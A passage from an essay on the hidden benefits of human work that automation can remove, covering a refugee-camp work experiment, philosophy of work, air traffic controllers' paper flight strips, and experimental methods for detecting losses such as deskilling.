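| Life satisfaction | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| Sociability | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| Self-worth | 0.14 | −0.09 |
| Sense of control | 0.23 | 0.04 |
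| Sense of stability | 0.25 | 0.07 |

The difference between work and cash on the overall index was far too large to be due to chance. The work and cash groups didn't clearly differ on life satisfaction or sociability. The share of people who screened positive for depression was ten percentage points lower in the work group than the control group's 84%. The share with moderate or severe depression was five points lower, but that difference could be due to chance. For comparison, a year of weekly counselling and education for Rohingya mothers in the same camps reduced depression by 0.15 standard deviations.

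Workers also reported feeling healthy on 0.8 more days a month than the control group, and did better on tests of memory and arithmetic. The tests matter because their results are harder to fake than reported happiness, which people can exaggerate to please a researcher. Six weeks after the job ended, the workers still reported less stress and greater well-being than the control group.

At the end of the eight weeks, Hussam and colleagues offered the workers one more week of work. Each worker named the lowest wage she would accept, and the researchers then drew a wage at random. She got the job at the drawn wage if it was at least as high as the wage she had named, so she gained nothing by overstating her figure. If a worker was willing to work for nothing, the researchers offered her up to 200 taka, about as much as the average refugee had in savings, to answer a brief survey instead.

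About 70% of the workers were willing to work for nothing, and 55% chose unpaid work over 200 taka. The share who would forgo cash is 66% in the abstract, which doesn't match this breakdown, but both figures are more than half. Nearly everyone who wanted the extra week completed the work. Some may have hoped that it would lead to another job, but a certificate of participation, which should have strengthened that hope, made no difference to workers' well-being.

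Hussam and colleagues could only partly explain why the work helped. People felt about 0.1 standard deviations worse for each day since they had last worked, so simply having a job wasn't enough. Workers didn't have more conversations on the days they worked. Those who received a calendar of their working days did no better than those who learned their schedule week by week, though both groups had some structure. The clearest sign was how people ranked their own value to their families. Work raised men's ranking and cash seemed to lower it, while women's rose slightly with either. This is closest to status on Jahoda's list, but within the household.

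Among women, work and cash had similar effects on the overall index. But only 223 women completed the final survey, and the difference between the sexes could be due to chance.

The job was easy and part-time, the employer was kind, and the refugees had few other ways to spend their time. An accountant who works 50 hours a week and has friends and hobbies might feel much better if she got the money without the work.

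### Goods internal to a practice

The refugees valued their job for what it did for their days and their standing at home, and another job might have done as much. The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre wrote about goods that people can get only from a particular activity. In *After Virtue* (1981), he imagined teaching chess to a child who doesn't want to learn, by offering him sweets for playing and more sweets for winning. As long as the child plays only for sweets, he has every reason to cheat if he can get away with it. In time he may come to value the analytical skill and imagination that chess demands. If he cheats then, he defeats himself, because he can't get those by cheating.

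MacIntyre called the sweets an *external good*, which people can obtain in many ways. He called the pleasures and achievements of playing well *internal goods*. These belong to a *practice*, a complex cooperative activity with its own standards of excellence. He counted farming and architecture as practices, but not planting turnips or bricklaying.

Someone who stops taking part in a practice loses its internal goods, even if a machine supplies the product. But the machine doesn't necessarily destroy those goods for people who continue. Computers have beaten the best human chess players since the late 1990s, and people still play, because nobody played mainly to obtain good moves. The internal goods are at greater risk when people can afford to spend their lives on a practice only because others pay for its product. If a machine makes furniture that customers like equally well, a cabinetmaker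 may have to give up the work, even though its internal goods are as real as before.

The camp experiment provides little evidence about MacIntyre's view. Marking pictures on a sheet has few standards of excellence, and he would probably not have called it a practice, just as he didn't call planting turnips one. The workers still benefited, so work can do people good without being a practice. Testing whether a practice gives people something more would require a different kind of job.

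### The experience machine

Robert Nozick argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that goods like these are more than feelings, so a machine that produced only the feelings would leave something out. He imagined a machine that could stimulate your brain so that you felt you were writing a great novel or making a friend, while you floated in a tank, unaware that it was unreal. Nozick thought most people would refuse to plug in for life, because they want to do certain things and be a certain kind of person, and the machine gives them only the experience of it.

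Nozick went on to imagine a *result machine*, which would produce in the world whatever result you would have produced yourself. We could no longer complain that nothing real happens, since the novel would exist and people could read it. This machine is also much closer to ordinary automation. He thought we would still object, because we want to live our own lives and the machine would be living them for us.

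People's reactions to the experience machine may show only that they dislike drastic change. The philosopher Felipe De Brigard (2010) reversed the scenario by asking students to imagine that they had been in such a machine all along. When he told them nothing about their real lives, nearly half chose to stay. If contact with reality mattered more than anything else, far more should have wanted to leave. But about half wanted to leave even though he hadn't promised that life outside would be pleasant, which is hard to explain if only feelings matter.

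The refugees' choice to turn down money and work unpaid fits Nozick's view and the opposing view equally well. They may have wanted to be useful or to feel useful, and all of them had reason to think the information would help. To distinguish these motives, researchers would have to tell some workers that nobody would use their sheets and see whether they still turned down the 200 taka.

### Drudgery and leisure

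Bertrand Russell thought that people greatly overrated work. In *In Praise of Idleness* (1932), he imagined an invention that let each worker make twice as many pins, when the world already had all the pins it needed. He wrote that in a sensible world pin makers would then work four hours a day instead of eight, but in the actual world half of them would lose their jobs while the rest stayed overworked. Russell wanted everyone to have free time to paint, study or follow their curiosity. John Danaher, in *Automation and Utopia* (2019), argued similarly that paid work is bad for many people and that we should welcome machines that free us from it.

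On this view, employment provides the benefits Jahoda identified only because we have arranged society around jobs. A choir also meets at fixed times, needs its members and gives them something to do together. The small gap between homemakers and employed people supports this view, as does the experience of people who have kept a club going.

The camp experiment doesn't refute Russell. Its workers did about seven and a half hours a week, far less than the 20 or more he proposed, so we can't tell from it whether a 40-hour week would have helped them or worn them out. It does count against the assumption, common in economic models, that people always regard work as a burden and need payment to accept it. But no group received the cash and joined a choir or a football league, so we don't know how much of the benefit came from employment and how much would have come from any organised activity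 where others expected them to turn up.

Hussam and colleagues note that the refugees could have organised a similar activity themselves but didn't. They take this as a sign that working for an employer gives a task a value it would otherwise lack. Another explanation is that recording what your neighbours are doing has little point unless somebody wants the records.

In *The Grasshopper* (1978), the philosopher Bernard Suits defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles" and argued that if machines met every need, games would be all that was left to do. People could still build houses or pursue science, but only as games, since a machine could give them the house or the answer whenever they asked. Suits thought this would be the ideal life, but he also imagined that many people would come to find it unbearable because they could no longer believe that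 anybody needed what they did.

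## Finding hidden benefits by studying the work first

Researchers needed data on thousands of men to link bus conductors' stair climbing to their heart health. Few organisations have such data when they decide to automate a task, but many hidden benefits are easier to find than that one. Before buying a machine, an employer can watch people do the work, ask them what would go wrong if they weren't there, and compare what it learns with the written job description.

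### Paper flight strips

Air traffic controllers have long used *flight strips*, narrow slips of paper each listing one flight's details, such as its route and planned altitude. They keep the strips beside the radar screen and write on them when a flight's instructions change. By the 1990s, engineers in several countries wanted to replace the paper with screens, for a good reason. Software can't reliably warn that two aircraft are on course to meet if one has changed altitude and the change is recorded only in a controller's handwriting.

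In Britain, sociologists studied air traffic controllers at work to help computer scientists design a new display. *From ethnographic record to system design* (Hughes, Randall and Shapiro, 1992) discusses how to turn such observations into a design, and *Cooperative Systems Design* (Sommerville, Bentley and colleagues, 1994) describes the project from the computer scientists' side. According to *Artifact as an Audit Trail*, a summary of the sociologists' research, two controllers, two assistants and a chief sat close enough to see and overhear one another. They recorded changes to a flight on its strip, so a colleague could read what had happened without interrupting anyone.

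*Is Paper Safer?* (Mackay, 1999) describes a longer study in France. Mackay followed one team of controllers at Athis-Mons, near Paris, for four months, including nights and weekends. She took detailed notes on more than 100 hours of work, filmed almost 50 of them, and showed controllers edited clips to check her interpretations. The engineers she spoke to had based their designs on official rules and documents. They thought that the paper strips mattered because of the information printed on them, and that choosing from a menu would therefore do the same job as writing on paper.

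Mackay saw controllers do more with the strips than read them. To put a new strip on the board, a controller had to take it from the printer, fit it into a holder and choose a place for it, which made her mentally register the flight. She could slide a strip sideways as a reminder to do something later. Most controllers who took over from a colleague touched every strip and moved some of them. Mackay thought moving the strips helped controllers more than the final arrangement did.

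The strips were also part of a routine that kept controllers alert. Controllers checked each aircraft in turn, on the radar and then on the strips, whether they had one aircraft or two dozen. Several controllers distrusted software that would take over this routine at busy times, because they feared they would get bored at quiet times and stop paying attention.

Controllers also used the strips to check and help one another. A radar controller spoke to the pilots while a planning controller organised the incoming flights. When a flight was going to need attention soon, the planner moved its strip to the edge of her colleague's view, or put it on top of his board if it was urgent. He could notice the strip but finish what he was doing first. Other members of the team often stood nearby chatting, but they followed the traffic as they talked and would break off in mid-sentence to answer a phone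 or help a colleague. A visiting American pilot mistook the chatting for a sign of how relaxed French controllers' lives were.

Managers could be wrong about much simpler facts. At Maastricht in the Netherlands, Mackay's host told her that controllers had moved from paper strips to electronic ones. In two days, the only person she saw use the electronic strips was a student taking his qualifying test. The others ignored them and wrote notes on pads made from old paper strips. They explained that the electronic strips were useless because they arranged themselves. In Amsterdam, another host said that controllers never wrote on their strips any more. The host let her take about 50 used strips, and she found writing on 80% of them.

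A short visit was enough to correct those descriptions. Estimating how much the strips contributed to safety was much harder, and Mackay didn't claim to have measured it. A sympathetic observer can find a use for almost any habit. Paper also had faults. One student who was too busy to deal with a strip stuffed it into his pocket and then forgot where it was.

### What happened when the strips went

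Experiments had already given some reason to doubt that controllers needed the strips. Albright, Truitt and colleagues (1996), in *How Controllers Compensate for the Lack of Flight Progress Strips*, asked 20 controllers in Atlanta to handle simulated traffic for 25 minutes with strips and for 25 minutes with only a notepad. Their performance and perceived workload did not differ. Without strips, they called up more flight plans on the computer, spent more time watching the radar and took longer to grant pilots' requests. The paper also describes an earlier experiment in which instructors who couldn't write on or move their strips did as well as others on most measures and were better at remembering to grant requests. Zingale, Gromelski and colleagues (1993), in *Influence of individual experience and flight strips on air traffic controller memory*, also found no difference in awareness or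 performance when controllers couldn't write on strips, but tested only eight people.

*When and Why Do Controllers Mark Flight Progress Strips?*, by Durso, Batsakes and colleagues, draws on about 220 hours of observation at five American centres, where controllers said that their marks helped them remember and communicate. They may have overestimated the help, but the Atlanta experiment tested controllers one at a time in a short simulation, so it could easily have missed benefits that arise when two people work side by side or when one person has to stay alert through a quiet night.

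*Using workload data to manage the deployment of change* (Turley and Janes, 2015) explains that NATS, Britain's main air traffic control company, returned to paper after its first attempt to introduce electronic strips at Prestwick, in Scotland, partly because of controllers' workload. NATS had collected more than 18,000 workload ratings from controllers at its centres, along with ratings of how well they were keeping track of the traffic. At similar levels of workload, the Prestwick controllers lost track more often with the electronic strips than with paper. The simulations before the launch had left out some of what made live work hard, such as phone calls that interrupted the planning controller, which an observer in the control room would have heard.

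NATS then worked with a group of controllers to reduce typing. The new version filled in some altitudes automatically and carried headings and speeds forward from one sector to the next. When NATS brought it back, supervisors kept the workload low, and a second team stood by with paper strips in case the controllers wanted to switch back. Controllers rated their awareness of the traffic as good or better 90% of the time, compared with 91% before. After a few months NATS removed the paper team, and the centre eventually handled as much traffic as it had with the old system. This is the company's own account and relies on controllers' self-ratings, but NATS at least had ratings from before the change for comparison.

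Athis-Mons, the centre Mackay studied, changed systems much later. DSNA (2024), the French air traffic service, announced that the centre would use a new electronic system, 4-Flight, for five weeks from November 2024, return to the old system over Christmas, and start using 4-Flight again in January. DSNA reduced the number of flights the centre could accept during the change. According to *Les points de blocage de la performance* (Capo-Canellas, 2026), a report for the French Senate, three of the country's five main en-route centres now have 4-Flight, while towers and approach centres still use paper.

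Mackay had warned that radical changes to controllers' working practices were likely to create dangerous, perhaps fatal, situations. The controllers at Prestwick did adapt, which counts against the strongest version of that warning. Their case fits better with *The Coordinative Functions of Flight Strips* (1999), for which Berndtsson and Normark studied the Copenhagen centre before a similar change. They concluded that computers could succeed if they preserved the ways strips helped people coordinate. Mackay herself suggested connecting real strips to the computer rather than keeping paper unchanged. Observation can identify what a replacement has to provide, but someone still has to test whether a particular replacement does.

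### Working to rule

Employees sometimes reveal unwritten parts of their work deliberately. In a *work-to-rule*, they protest by following the rules exactly and doing nothing more. American air traffic controllers did this in the summer of 1968, when their association told members to keep strictly to the official distances between aircraft, and long delays followed. One of the French controllers told Mackay that such a protest could cut traffic by half or more. If this one person's estimate is even roughly right, a machine that followed the written rules perfectly would handle far fewer flights than the people it replaced.

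An organisation can learn from this without waiting for a dispute. It can give the manual to someone who has never done the job, ask her to work through some old cases using only the manual, and note where she gets stuck. It can also ask experienced staff which daily tasks they would drop if they did only what their contracts required.

This method finds omissions that stop or slow the work within days. A work-to-rule at Athis-Mons would quickly have delayed aircraft, but it wouldn't have shown that student controllers learned from the explanations senior colleagues gave them in quiet periods. People in a dispute also have a reason to choose the slowest reading of every rule. Some unwritten practices are better dropped. Controllers often let pilots fly directly between distant points instead of along the planned route, which saves time but makes conflicts with other aircraft more likely.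 A work-to-rule would show the time saved but not the extra risk.

### The pre-mortem

The psychologist Gary Klein recommended the *pre-mortem* as a way to get people to voice doubts before a project begins. The leader tells the team to imagine that the project has already failed. Each person spends a few minutes alone writing down why, and the team collects the reasons and looks for ways to change the plan. People who would hesitate to criticise a popular plan can do so more easily when everyone has been told to explain its failure.

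When Klein described the method in *Harvard Business Review* in 2007, he cited an experiment by Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington (1989), who asked people to explain imaginary events. They varied whether the event lay in the past or the future and whether its outcome was certain. People wrote longer explanations, with more specific incidents, when told that the outcome was certain. Whether the event lay in the past or the future made little difference. Klein wrote that imagining an event had already happened made people 30% better at correctly identifying the reasons for future outcomes, but the experiment could not show this, because nobody could check whether the reasons given for imaginary events were correct.

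Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins tested the full method in 2010. They gave 178 people a plan for handling a flu epidemic at a university and asked them to evaluate it in different ways, such as listing its advantages and disadvantages or doing a pre-mortem. The pre-mortem lowered people's confidence in the plan the most. That is useful if they were overconfident, but it would also reduce support for a sound plan. The study didn't test whether a pre-mortem finds the problems that later occur, and Klein was evaluating his own method.

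The evidence is therefore enough to justify an hour's meeting, but not to treat the resulting list as complete. If the leader asks the team to imagine only that "the chatbot has failed", most people will probably describe wrong answers and crashes. To look for hidden benefits, the leader could ask them to imagine that the chatbot has met every target in its contract for two years, yet the company regrets buying it. The meeting should include people who receive the work as well as those who do it, since a team can only imagine losses that somebody in the room knows enough to describe.

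### Hazard analysis of a missing person

Engineers in dangerous industries use more systematic methods, such as the *hazard and operability study* (HAZOP), which chemical companies developed in the 1960s. A team goes through a plant one part at a time and applies words such as "no", "more", "less" and "reverse" to what each part should do. For a pipe, the team might consider "no flow" and ask what could stop the liquid and what would happen next.

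*System-theoretic process analysis* (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gives more attention to people and software. The analysts first list the losses they want to prevent and the conditions that could lead to them. Next, they draw a diagram showing who or what controls each part of the system and what information each controller gets back. They then look for ways each control action could become unsafe and work out the possible causes.

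To study automation, analysts can apply this to an action that a person will no longer perform. Suppose an electronic display replaces the planning controller who puts an urgent strip in front of her colleague. The analysts would consider four possibilities:

- *The warning never comes.* The display lists the flight, but nothing draws the radar controller's attention to it.
- *A warning does harm.* It interrupts him while he is separating two other aircraft.
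- *It comes at the wrong time.* The aircraft has already entered his sector, so he has fewer ways to avoid the conflict.
- *It lasts too long or ends too soon.* It goes on flashing after he has dealt with the flight, or disappears before he has read it.

The planner could avoid most of these problems because she could see what the controller was doing. The analysis therefore replaces a vague worry about losing the human touch with a testable requirement that the display take account of whether the controller is busy.

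The analysts still have to list the right losses. If they list only collisions, they won't look at how students learn to control traffic. STPA allows them to include any loss the people concerned care about, so they could add "too few qualified controllers in ten years". They also need to know that the planner uses the strip in this way. An official description saying only "planner receives and organises incoming traffic" would give them nothing to analyse, so it makes sense to observe the work first. The method also doesn't estimate how likely each problem is.

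### A checklist for customer support

These methods can be combined. Suppose a broadband company wants a chatbot to replace its first-line support staff, who answer customers first and pass on problems they can't solve. The stated objective is to resolve enquiries quickly. Before buying anything, the company sends someone to sit with the staff for several shifts, including one during a network failure. It also asks the staff what they do that isn't in the script, and holds a pre-mortem with the technicians who receive the difficult cases.

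| Question | What the company might find | What it could do before automating |
|---|---|---|
| Who else uses the output? | Technicians read the staff's notes to locate faults; the billing department hears which charges confuse people | Give both departments some of the chatbot's records and see whether they can still do their work |
| Who learns from it? | Support staff learn how the network fails, and some become technicians | Count how many technicians started in support, and find out what it would cost to train others |
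| What do people catch? | A caller who seems to be impersonating a customer; an elderly man who is about to pay a fraudster; a refund with an extra zero | Collect cases in which staff departed from the script, and run them through the chatbot |
| What would the company miss first? | Early reports of a new fault that isn't in the help pages | Record how long technicians now take to hear of a new fault, then keep measuring after the change |

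The company can put a rough price on some of these benefits. Suppose nine of its new technicians each year come from support, and an outsider costs $20,000 more to train. Replacing those nine with outsiders would add $180,000 a year in training costs. The company would still come out well ahead if the chatbot saves $1 million a year, but if it saves only $150,000, this cost alone would exceed the savings.

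Automation may increase some benefits. Software can search all the calls, while each member of staff hears only a small share, so it may detect sooner that one street has lost its connection. A customer whose broadband fails at three in the morning would no longer have to wait for the office to open. The elderly man is harder to help, because the person who helps him now may be responding to hesitation in his voice. The company could make it easy for customers to reach a person, but the man might not ask for one if he doesn't know that he is being cheated.

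The last question in the table, how long technicians take to hear of a new fault, gives the company an early sign that something has gone wrong. Commonwealth Bank counted the calls that still reached its staff, but that number can fall because the bot has solved people's problems or because callers have given up. The time technicians take to hear of a fault doesn't have this ambiguity. This measure would be even more informative if the company kept human support in some regions as a holdout group.

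The checklist depends on somebody noticing the benefit, so it would probably have missed any protection that climbing stairs gave the bus conductors' hearts. An analyst using the abstraction hierarchy would probably have missed it too.

### Chesterton's fence

People often justify this sort of inquiry with a parable that the English writer G. K. Chesterton told in *The Thing* (1929). A reformer finds a fence across a road, sees no use for it and wants to clear it away. A wiser reformer refuses to let him until he has found out what it is for. Chesterton reasoned that whoever built the fence must have thought it would do some good. The rule still allows removal, since the first reformer may find that the fence's purpose was bad or no longer applies.

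This advice is sensible for strips that controllers insist on keeping, but it directs attention to why people created a practice, which often has nothing to do with the benefits at risk. A reformer who knew that the bus conductors climbed the stairs to collect fares could have installed ticket machines without realizing that anything else would be lost.

The opposite mistake is to find a benefit and assume that the practice exists because of it. The Norwegian philosopher Jon Elster criticised social scientists for this in *Explaining Technical Change* (1983) and other works. A *functional explanation* accounts for a practice by its good effects, such as the claim that a ceremony exists because it holds a group together. Elster argued that the effect alone explains nothing. If nobody intended the benefit or knows about it, the explanation has to include a mechanism by which the benefit keeps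 the practice going. In biology, natural selection usually provides that mechanism, since animals with a useful trait leave more offspring. Social scientists often assumed a similar mechanism without finding one, and Elster included Merton's latent functions in his criticism.

His argument matters here because people may treat a practice's long survival as evidence of its value. A monthly report may survive for 20 years only because nobody has the authority to cancel it. The survival of the flight strips is better evidence, since French controllers could reject systems they considered unsafe. They also had a strong reason to care about safety, because they could go to prison after an accident. Even so, Mackay reports that in 1965 they demanded a bonus before using a new keyboard that also improved their radar display. Their resistance to a system was therefore partly a judgement about safety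 and partly a way to bargain.

The effects are still real despite Elster's criticism. Climbing stairs may have protected the conductors even though this had no influence on whether the company kept conductors. An analyst should therefore separate the history of a practice from its present effects, and look for harmful effects as carefully as good ones. Every activity has more effects than anyone could list. The support staff's conversations with customers may comfort lonely people, spread rumours about a rival company and give some of the staff headaches. A rule that forbade automation until somebody had explained every effect would therefore forbid it permanently, and would also protect practices that do more harm than good.

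Delaying a new system to study the work first can also harm people, who may have no part in the study. Capo-Canellas puts the flight delays caused by French air traffic control in 2025 at 6.6 million minutes, which cost airlines about €800 million. He partly blames old technology, and 4-Flight, the replacement system, is more than ten years late. But he also blames staff shortages and rigid working arrangements, and about 70% of the delay came from Aix-en-Provence and Reims, two of the three centres that already had 4-Flight. It is therefore hard to tell how much time passengers would have saved if 4-Flight had replaced the strips sooner.

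How long to study the work depends largely on how easy the change is to reverse. If the broadband company starts by automating billing questions and keeps enough trained staff to take the calls back within a week, a few days of observation might be enough. If it plans to close its only support centre and dismiss everyone who knows how the network fails, it has good reason to spend several months finding out what those people do.

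## Testing for hidden losses by experiment

The broadband company can watch its support staff and learn that they warn technicians about new faults and stop some customers from paying fraudsters. To learn how much this is worth, or whether technicians would soon find another way to hear of the faults, it has to change something and compare the results. There are five main ways to do this, and each can miss losses that another would find.

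### The unaided test

An unaided test is the most direct way to detect deskilling. It can also detect never-skilling if some of the people tested learned the work without the machine. The main difficulty is that it often needs many cases.

Suppose a hospital wants to know whether its doctors' unassisted detection rate has fallen from 28% to 22%, about the fall in the Polish colonoscopy study. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed, and wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall this large, which statisticians call 80% *power*. The number of examinations it needs in each period is

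*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two detection rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the 5% significance level and 80% power. The formula gives 7.84 × 0.3732 / 0.0036, or about 813 examinations before and 813 after. To detect a fall of three points, from 28% to 25%, the hospital would need about 3,390 in each period.

These figures assume that every examination is independent, but examinations by the same doctor tend to have similar results. If the hospital compares two groups of doctors, it should multiply *n* by

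1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

where *m* is the number of examinations per doctor and ρ is the correlation between results from the same doctor. With 40 examinations each and a ρ of 0.02, 813 becomes about 1,450. More examinations per doctor help only up to a point. With this ρ, the hospital would need at least 17 doctors in each group, however many patients each one examined. Testing the same doctors before and after removes the lasting differences between them, but some doctors may still change more than others.

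A clinic that set aside ten examinations a week would need about 19 months to complete each period, and those examinations would also give its doctors practice. If it stopped at 100 examinations in each period, it would miss a six-point fall more than 80% of the time. A small organisation that finds "no significant change" has therefore learned very little. It would do better to pool its results with similar organisations, or to test staff on recorded cases with known answers.

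Rare failures are even harder to detect. An organisation would need about 23,500 emergencies in each period to detect a rise in missed emergencies from one in 1,000 to two in 1,000. The practical alternative is to stage the failures. Sánchez describes a study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 mammograms with and without AI prompts, in a set with far more AI errors than usual. Of the cancers that the AI had missed, the readers found a median of 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. The study is small, and people may behave differently when errors are so common, but the researchers didn't have to wait years for enough errors to occur. However, staged tests, like Bainbridge's simulators, cover only the failures that somebody foresees.

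The result also depends on who is tested. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a programming website that can't enforce a ban on AI, and linked some of them to two supervised competitions that prohibit it. Yao inferred AI use from practice records, since people who rely on AI tend to solve more problems at the first attempt and do less debugging. Among users with no link to either competition, those who showed more of this pattern improved more slowly after ChatGPT's release. Among recent entrants who reached the university competition, those who shifted more towards the pattern tended to have higher team scores, though this result was borderline (*p* = 0.055).

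Yao's explanation is that the qualifying rounds had already excluded people who let AI do their practice for them. If so, someone who tested only the finalists would conclude that AI was harmless. An employer could make the same mistake by testing only the trainees it had kept.

An average can also hide a loss. Yao describes a three-month experiment by Autor and colleagues with patent lawyers. On a later task without AI, junior lawyers who had used AI earlier did no better on average than those who had not, but their scores were more often either poor or good.

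### The long-term holdout group

A holdout group can reveal losses unrelated to skill if somebody measures them for long enough. Online platforms have the most experience with this method. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) collects what 26 experts from platforms and universities had learned about it. Most platform experiments last between three days and three months.

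In a longer experiment, Facebook switched off some of the quality rules in its ranking system for a random group of users. The rules against clickbait and pages full of advertising mattered most. After a month, these users were more active than others by most measures, so the rules appeared to be reducing activity. But after two years, they were less active than others. In another experiment, Facebook sent some users only the most relevant notifications. The time they spent on the site fell at first, but after a year it was higher than in the comparison group.

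Such reversals seem to be rare. The experts at the workshop thought so, and thought that published accounts exaggerate them because they make better stories. In 95% of 200 experiments at Netflix, two weeks of data would have led to the same decision as two months of data. But losing a skill or a reputation can take longer than two months. Companies also tend to stop experiments with large effects early, so the ones that run for years aren't typical.

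Running a holdout for years requires engineers to maintain two systems, and if the machine is an improvement, the people without it keep getting worse service. The machine also usually changes during the experiment, so the final comparison may describe several versions, none still in use.

Comparing against a holdout group won't reveal a loss that also affects the holdout group. Suppose a random half of programmers get a chatbot and stop posting answers in public. The other half will find fewer answers too, so comparing the two halves would show the chatbot's private benefit but not the damage to the shared stock of answers. Detecting that damage would require comparing whole communities. The broadband company could similarly keep human support for an entire region with its own technicians. But this makes the sample much smaller, because a company with six regions has only six units to compare,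 however many customers it has.

### Supplying the output without the activity

A holdout comparison measures the total effect of automation, but it doesn't distinguish a loss caused by the machine's poorer output from one caused by people no longer doing the activity. Researchers can separate the two by giving people the finished output while somebody else does the work, much as one group in the refugee-camp experiment received the pay without the job.

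Yao summarises research by Melumad and Yun in which people who learned about a topic from a language model's summary gained shallower knowledge than people who searched the web and put the information together themselves. The summary and the search results may have contained different facts, so a stricter experiment would pair the participants. One would search and take notes, the other would study exactly those notes, and both would take the same test. Psychologists call the second person a *yoked control*. If the searcher did better, the searching itself would probably be the reason, though she might also have remembered things she didn't write down.

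An organisation can use this design before it buys a machine. For two months, the broadband company could give half its technicians written fault reports prepared by a supervisor, while the other half kept talking to the support staff. If both halves found faults equally quickly, the conversations were probably adding little to that part of the work.

This design isolates a by-product, so it leaves out effects that depend on the machine or on how managers respond to it. The supervisor's reports would not include a chatbot's mistakes, and the company would not learn whether its managers would later use the saving to double each technician's workload. The test also can't detect the loss of by-products that take longer to fade than the experiment lasts.

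### Staged rollout with a fixed way back

Few organisations can introduce a new system everywhere at once, so they can compare staff who already have it with staff who are still waiting. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied the gradual introduction of an AI assistant to 5,172 customer-support agents. With the assistant, agents resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. Less experienced and less skilled agents improved in both speed and quality, but the quality of the most experienced and skilled agents' work fell slightly, a loss that the average does not show.

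Managers often introduce a system first in the teams they expect to benefit most, which makes it look better than it is. In a *stepped-wedge trial*, researchers draw lots to decide when each team gets the system. Sánchez describes one in four stroke centres, where software looked for blocked arteries on scans and alerted the treatment team. Among 243 patients, the software shortened the time until doctors began removing the clot by about 11 minutes. The researchers had chosen the trial's size to measure treatment times, so it was not designed to show whether patients recovered better.

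A staged rollout allows comparison between sites with and without the system only until the last site gets it. If a skill fades by 10% a year and the rollout takes one year, the first site will have lost only a tenth of the skill by then. Staged rollouts are therefore good at finding quick losses, such as delayed orders in an emergency, but poor at finding slow ones unless the organisation leaves a few sites without the system.

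The organisation sets the terms for going back before the launch. It decides which result would make it return to the old method, who will make that decision, and how long it will keep the staff and equipment needed to return. The paper team at Prestwick kept a return possible for a few months. If the organisation doesn't decide these things in advance, the managers who chose the system may end up judging it when their budgets already include the savings.

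Reversing the automation also provides evidence. If technicians hear of faults later when the chatbot replaces the support staff, and sooner again when the staff return, coincidence becomes a less likely explanation. But if the delay persists after the staff return, the chatbot may still have caused it, because the staff might have lost touch with the network while they were away.

### Outages and bans

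Sometimes an event outside researchers' control takes the machine away. If the event's timing is unrelated to the people affected, researchers can treat it as a *natural experiment*.

In *AIDA*, Wu (2026) compiled a register of 5,868 AI service outages from 2025 and 2026 and compared them with activity on Ethereum, a public digital ledger where automated programs trade with one another. The ledger records the release of new trading programs and the trades they make. On the day of an eight-hour outage, the number of accounts releasing a new trading program fell to about 67% of its usual level, and it rebounded on the third day. Programs already in use traded as before. Wu concludes that developers depend on AI to write these programs, but that the programs don't need it to run.

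The ledger doesn't record which developers use AI. A programmer who could write the code herself may sensibly wait a day for the service to return, so the result doesn't show that developers have lost the ability to work alone. In Brynjolfsson and colleagues' study, customer support agents who had used an AI assistant still worked faster during outages than they had before they got it, which suggests that they had learned from it.

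People have less reason to wait for a tool to return when the interruption is long. In 2023, Italy banned ChatGPT for four weeks. *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) compared programmers in Italy with those in France and Portugal, using four months of GitHub activity from 88,022 people. During the ban, the Italians' coding activity fell by 6.4% and their use of new programming languages by 8.4%. When ChatGPT returned, their reviews, discussions and problem reports increased by 9.6%. An earlier study by Kreitmeir and Raschky compared only the four days before the ban with its first four days, and found no significant overall effect on output.

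The increase in reviews and discussions is a gain, though the decline of Stack Overflow might have led us to expect a loss. The result for new languages is harder to interpret. Bonabi and colleagues treat it as a measure of learning, but a programmer can write code in a new language with ChatGPT's help and remember little of it.

A more recent ban was less informative about hidden losses. In June 2026, a US export-control directive cut off access to Claude Fable 5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, for 19 days. Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, compared 297 programmers who had used Fable 5 with 8,908 who had used only an older Anthropic model. Hua measured the share of their proposed code changes that became part of a project within a week. Access to Fable 5 raised that share by an estimated 1.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval −1.4 to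 4.3), which could be due to chance. Most Fable 5 users had switched to the older model during the ban, so the study compared two AI systems and can't show what the programmers could do unaided. The measure was also weak, because in a sample of about 2,000 changes, programmers had approved 95% of the accepted ones themselves.

Strikes remove people while the machines stay. They can quickly reveal which tasks only people were doing, but managers usually prepare for them by postponing work or bringing in substitutes. Bans and outages, which remove the machine, can also mislead. If people had organised their day around the machine, the disruption can make them look less capable than they would be after a week without it.

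### Predicting late outcomes from early ones

Many losses would appear only after the end of any experiment an organisation was willing to run. The economists Athey, Chetty, Imbens and Kang developed the *surrogate index* to estimate late effects from early measures, which they call *surrogates*. Researchers first use older records that include both the early measures and the late outcome to work out what late outcome usually follows given early results. They then run a short experiment and compare the predicted late outcomes of people with and without the machine.

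Let *S* stand for a person's early results, *X* for background facts such as her age, and *Y* for the late outcome. The index is the average late outcome among people with the same *S* and *X*:

μ(*S*, *X*) = E[*Y* | *S*, *X*]

*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) sets out three assumptions behind the method. The choice of who gets the machine must be as good as random, given *X*. The link between early results and the late outcome must be the same in the experiment as in the older records. The most demanding assumption is *surrogacy*. If *A* records whether a person had the machine, surrogacy requires

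*A* ⊥ *Y* | *S*, *X*

This means that once we know someone's early results and background, also knowing whether she had the machine doesn't help us predict her late outcome. The machine can therefore affect the late outcome only through the early results that the researchers measured as surrogates.

An unnoticed by-product breaks this assumption. Suppose a university wants to predict how a writing assistant will affect next year's unaided exam. In its old records, each extra essay mark went with an extra half mark in the exam. The assistant raises essay marks by 10, so the index predicts a gain of 5 in the exam. But students who use it also lose practice in reasoning. That loss lowers their exam marks by 8 and doesn't show in their essays. Even if better essays help them as much as before, the true effect is 5 − 8, or −3. Testing more students would make the prediction more precise, but it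 would still be wrong.

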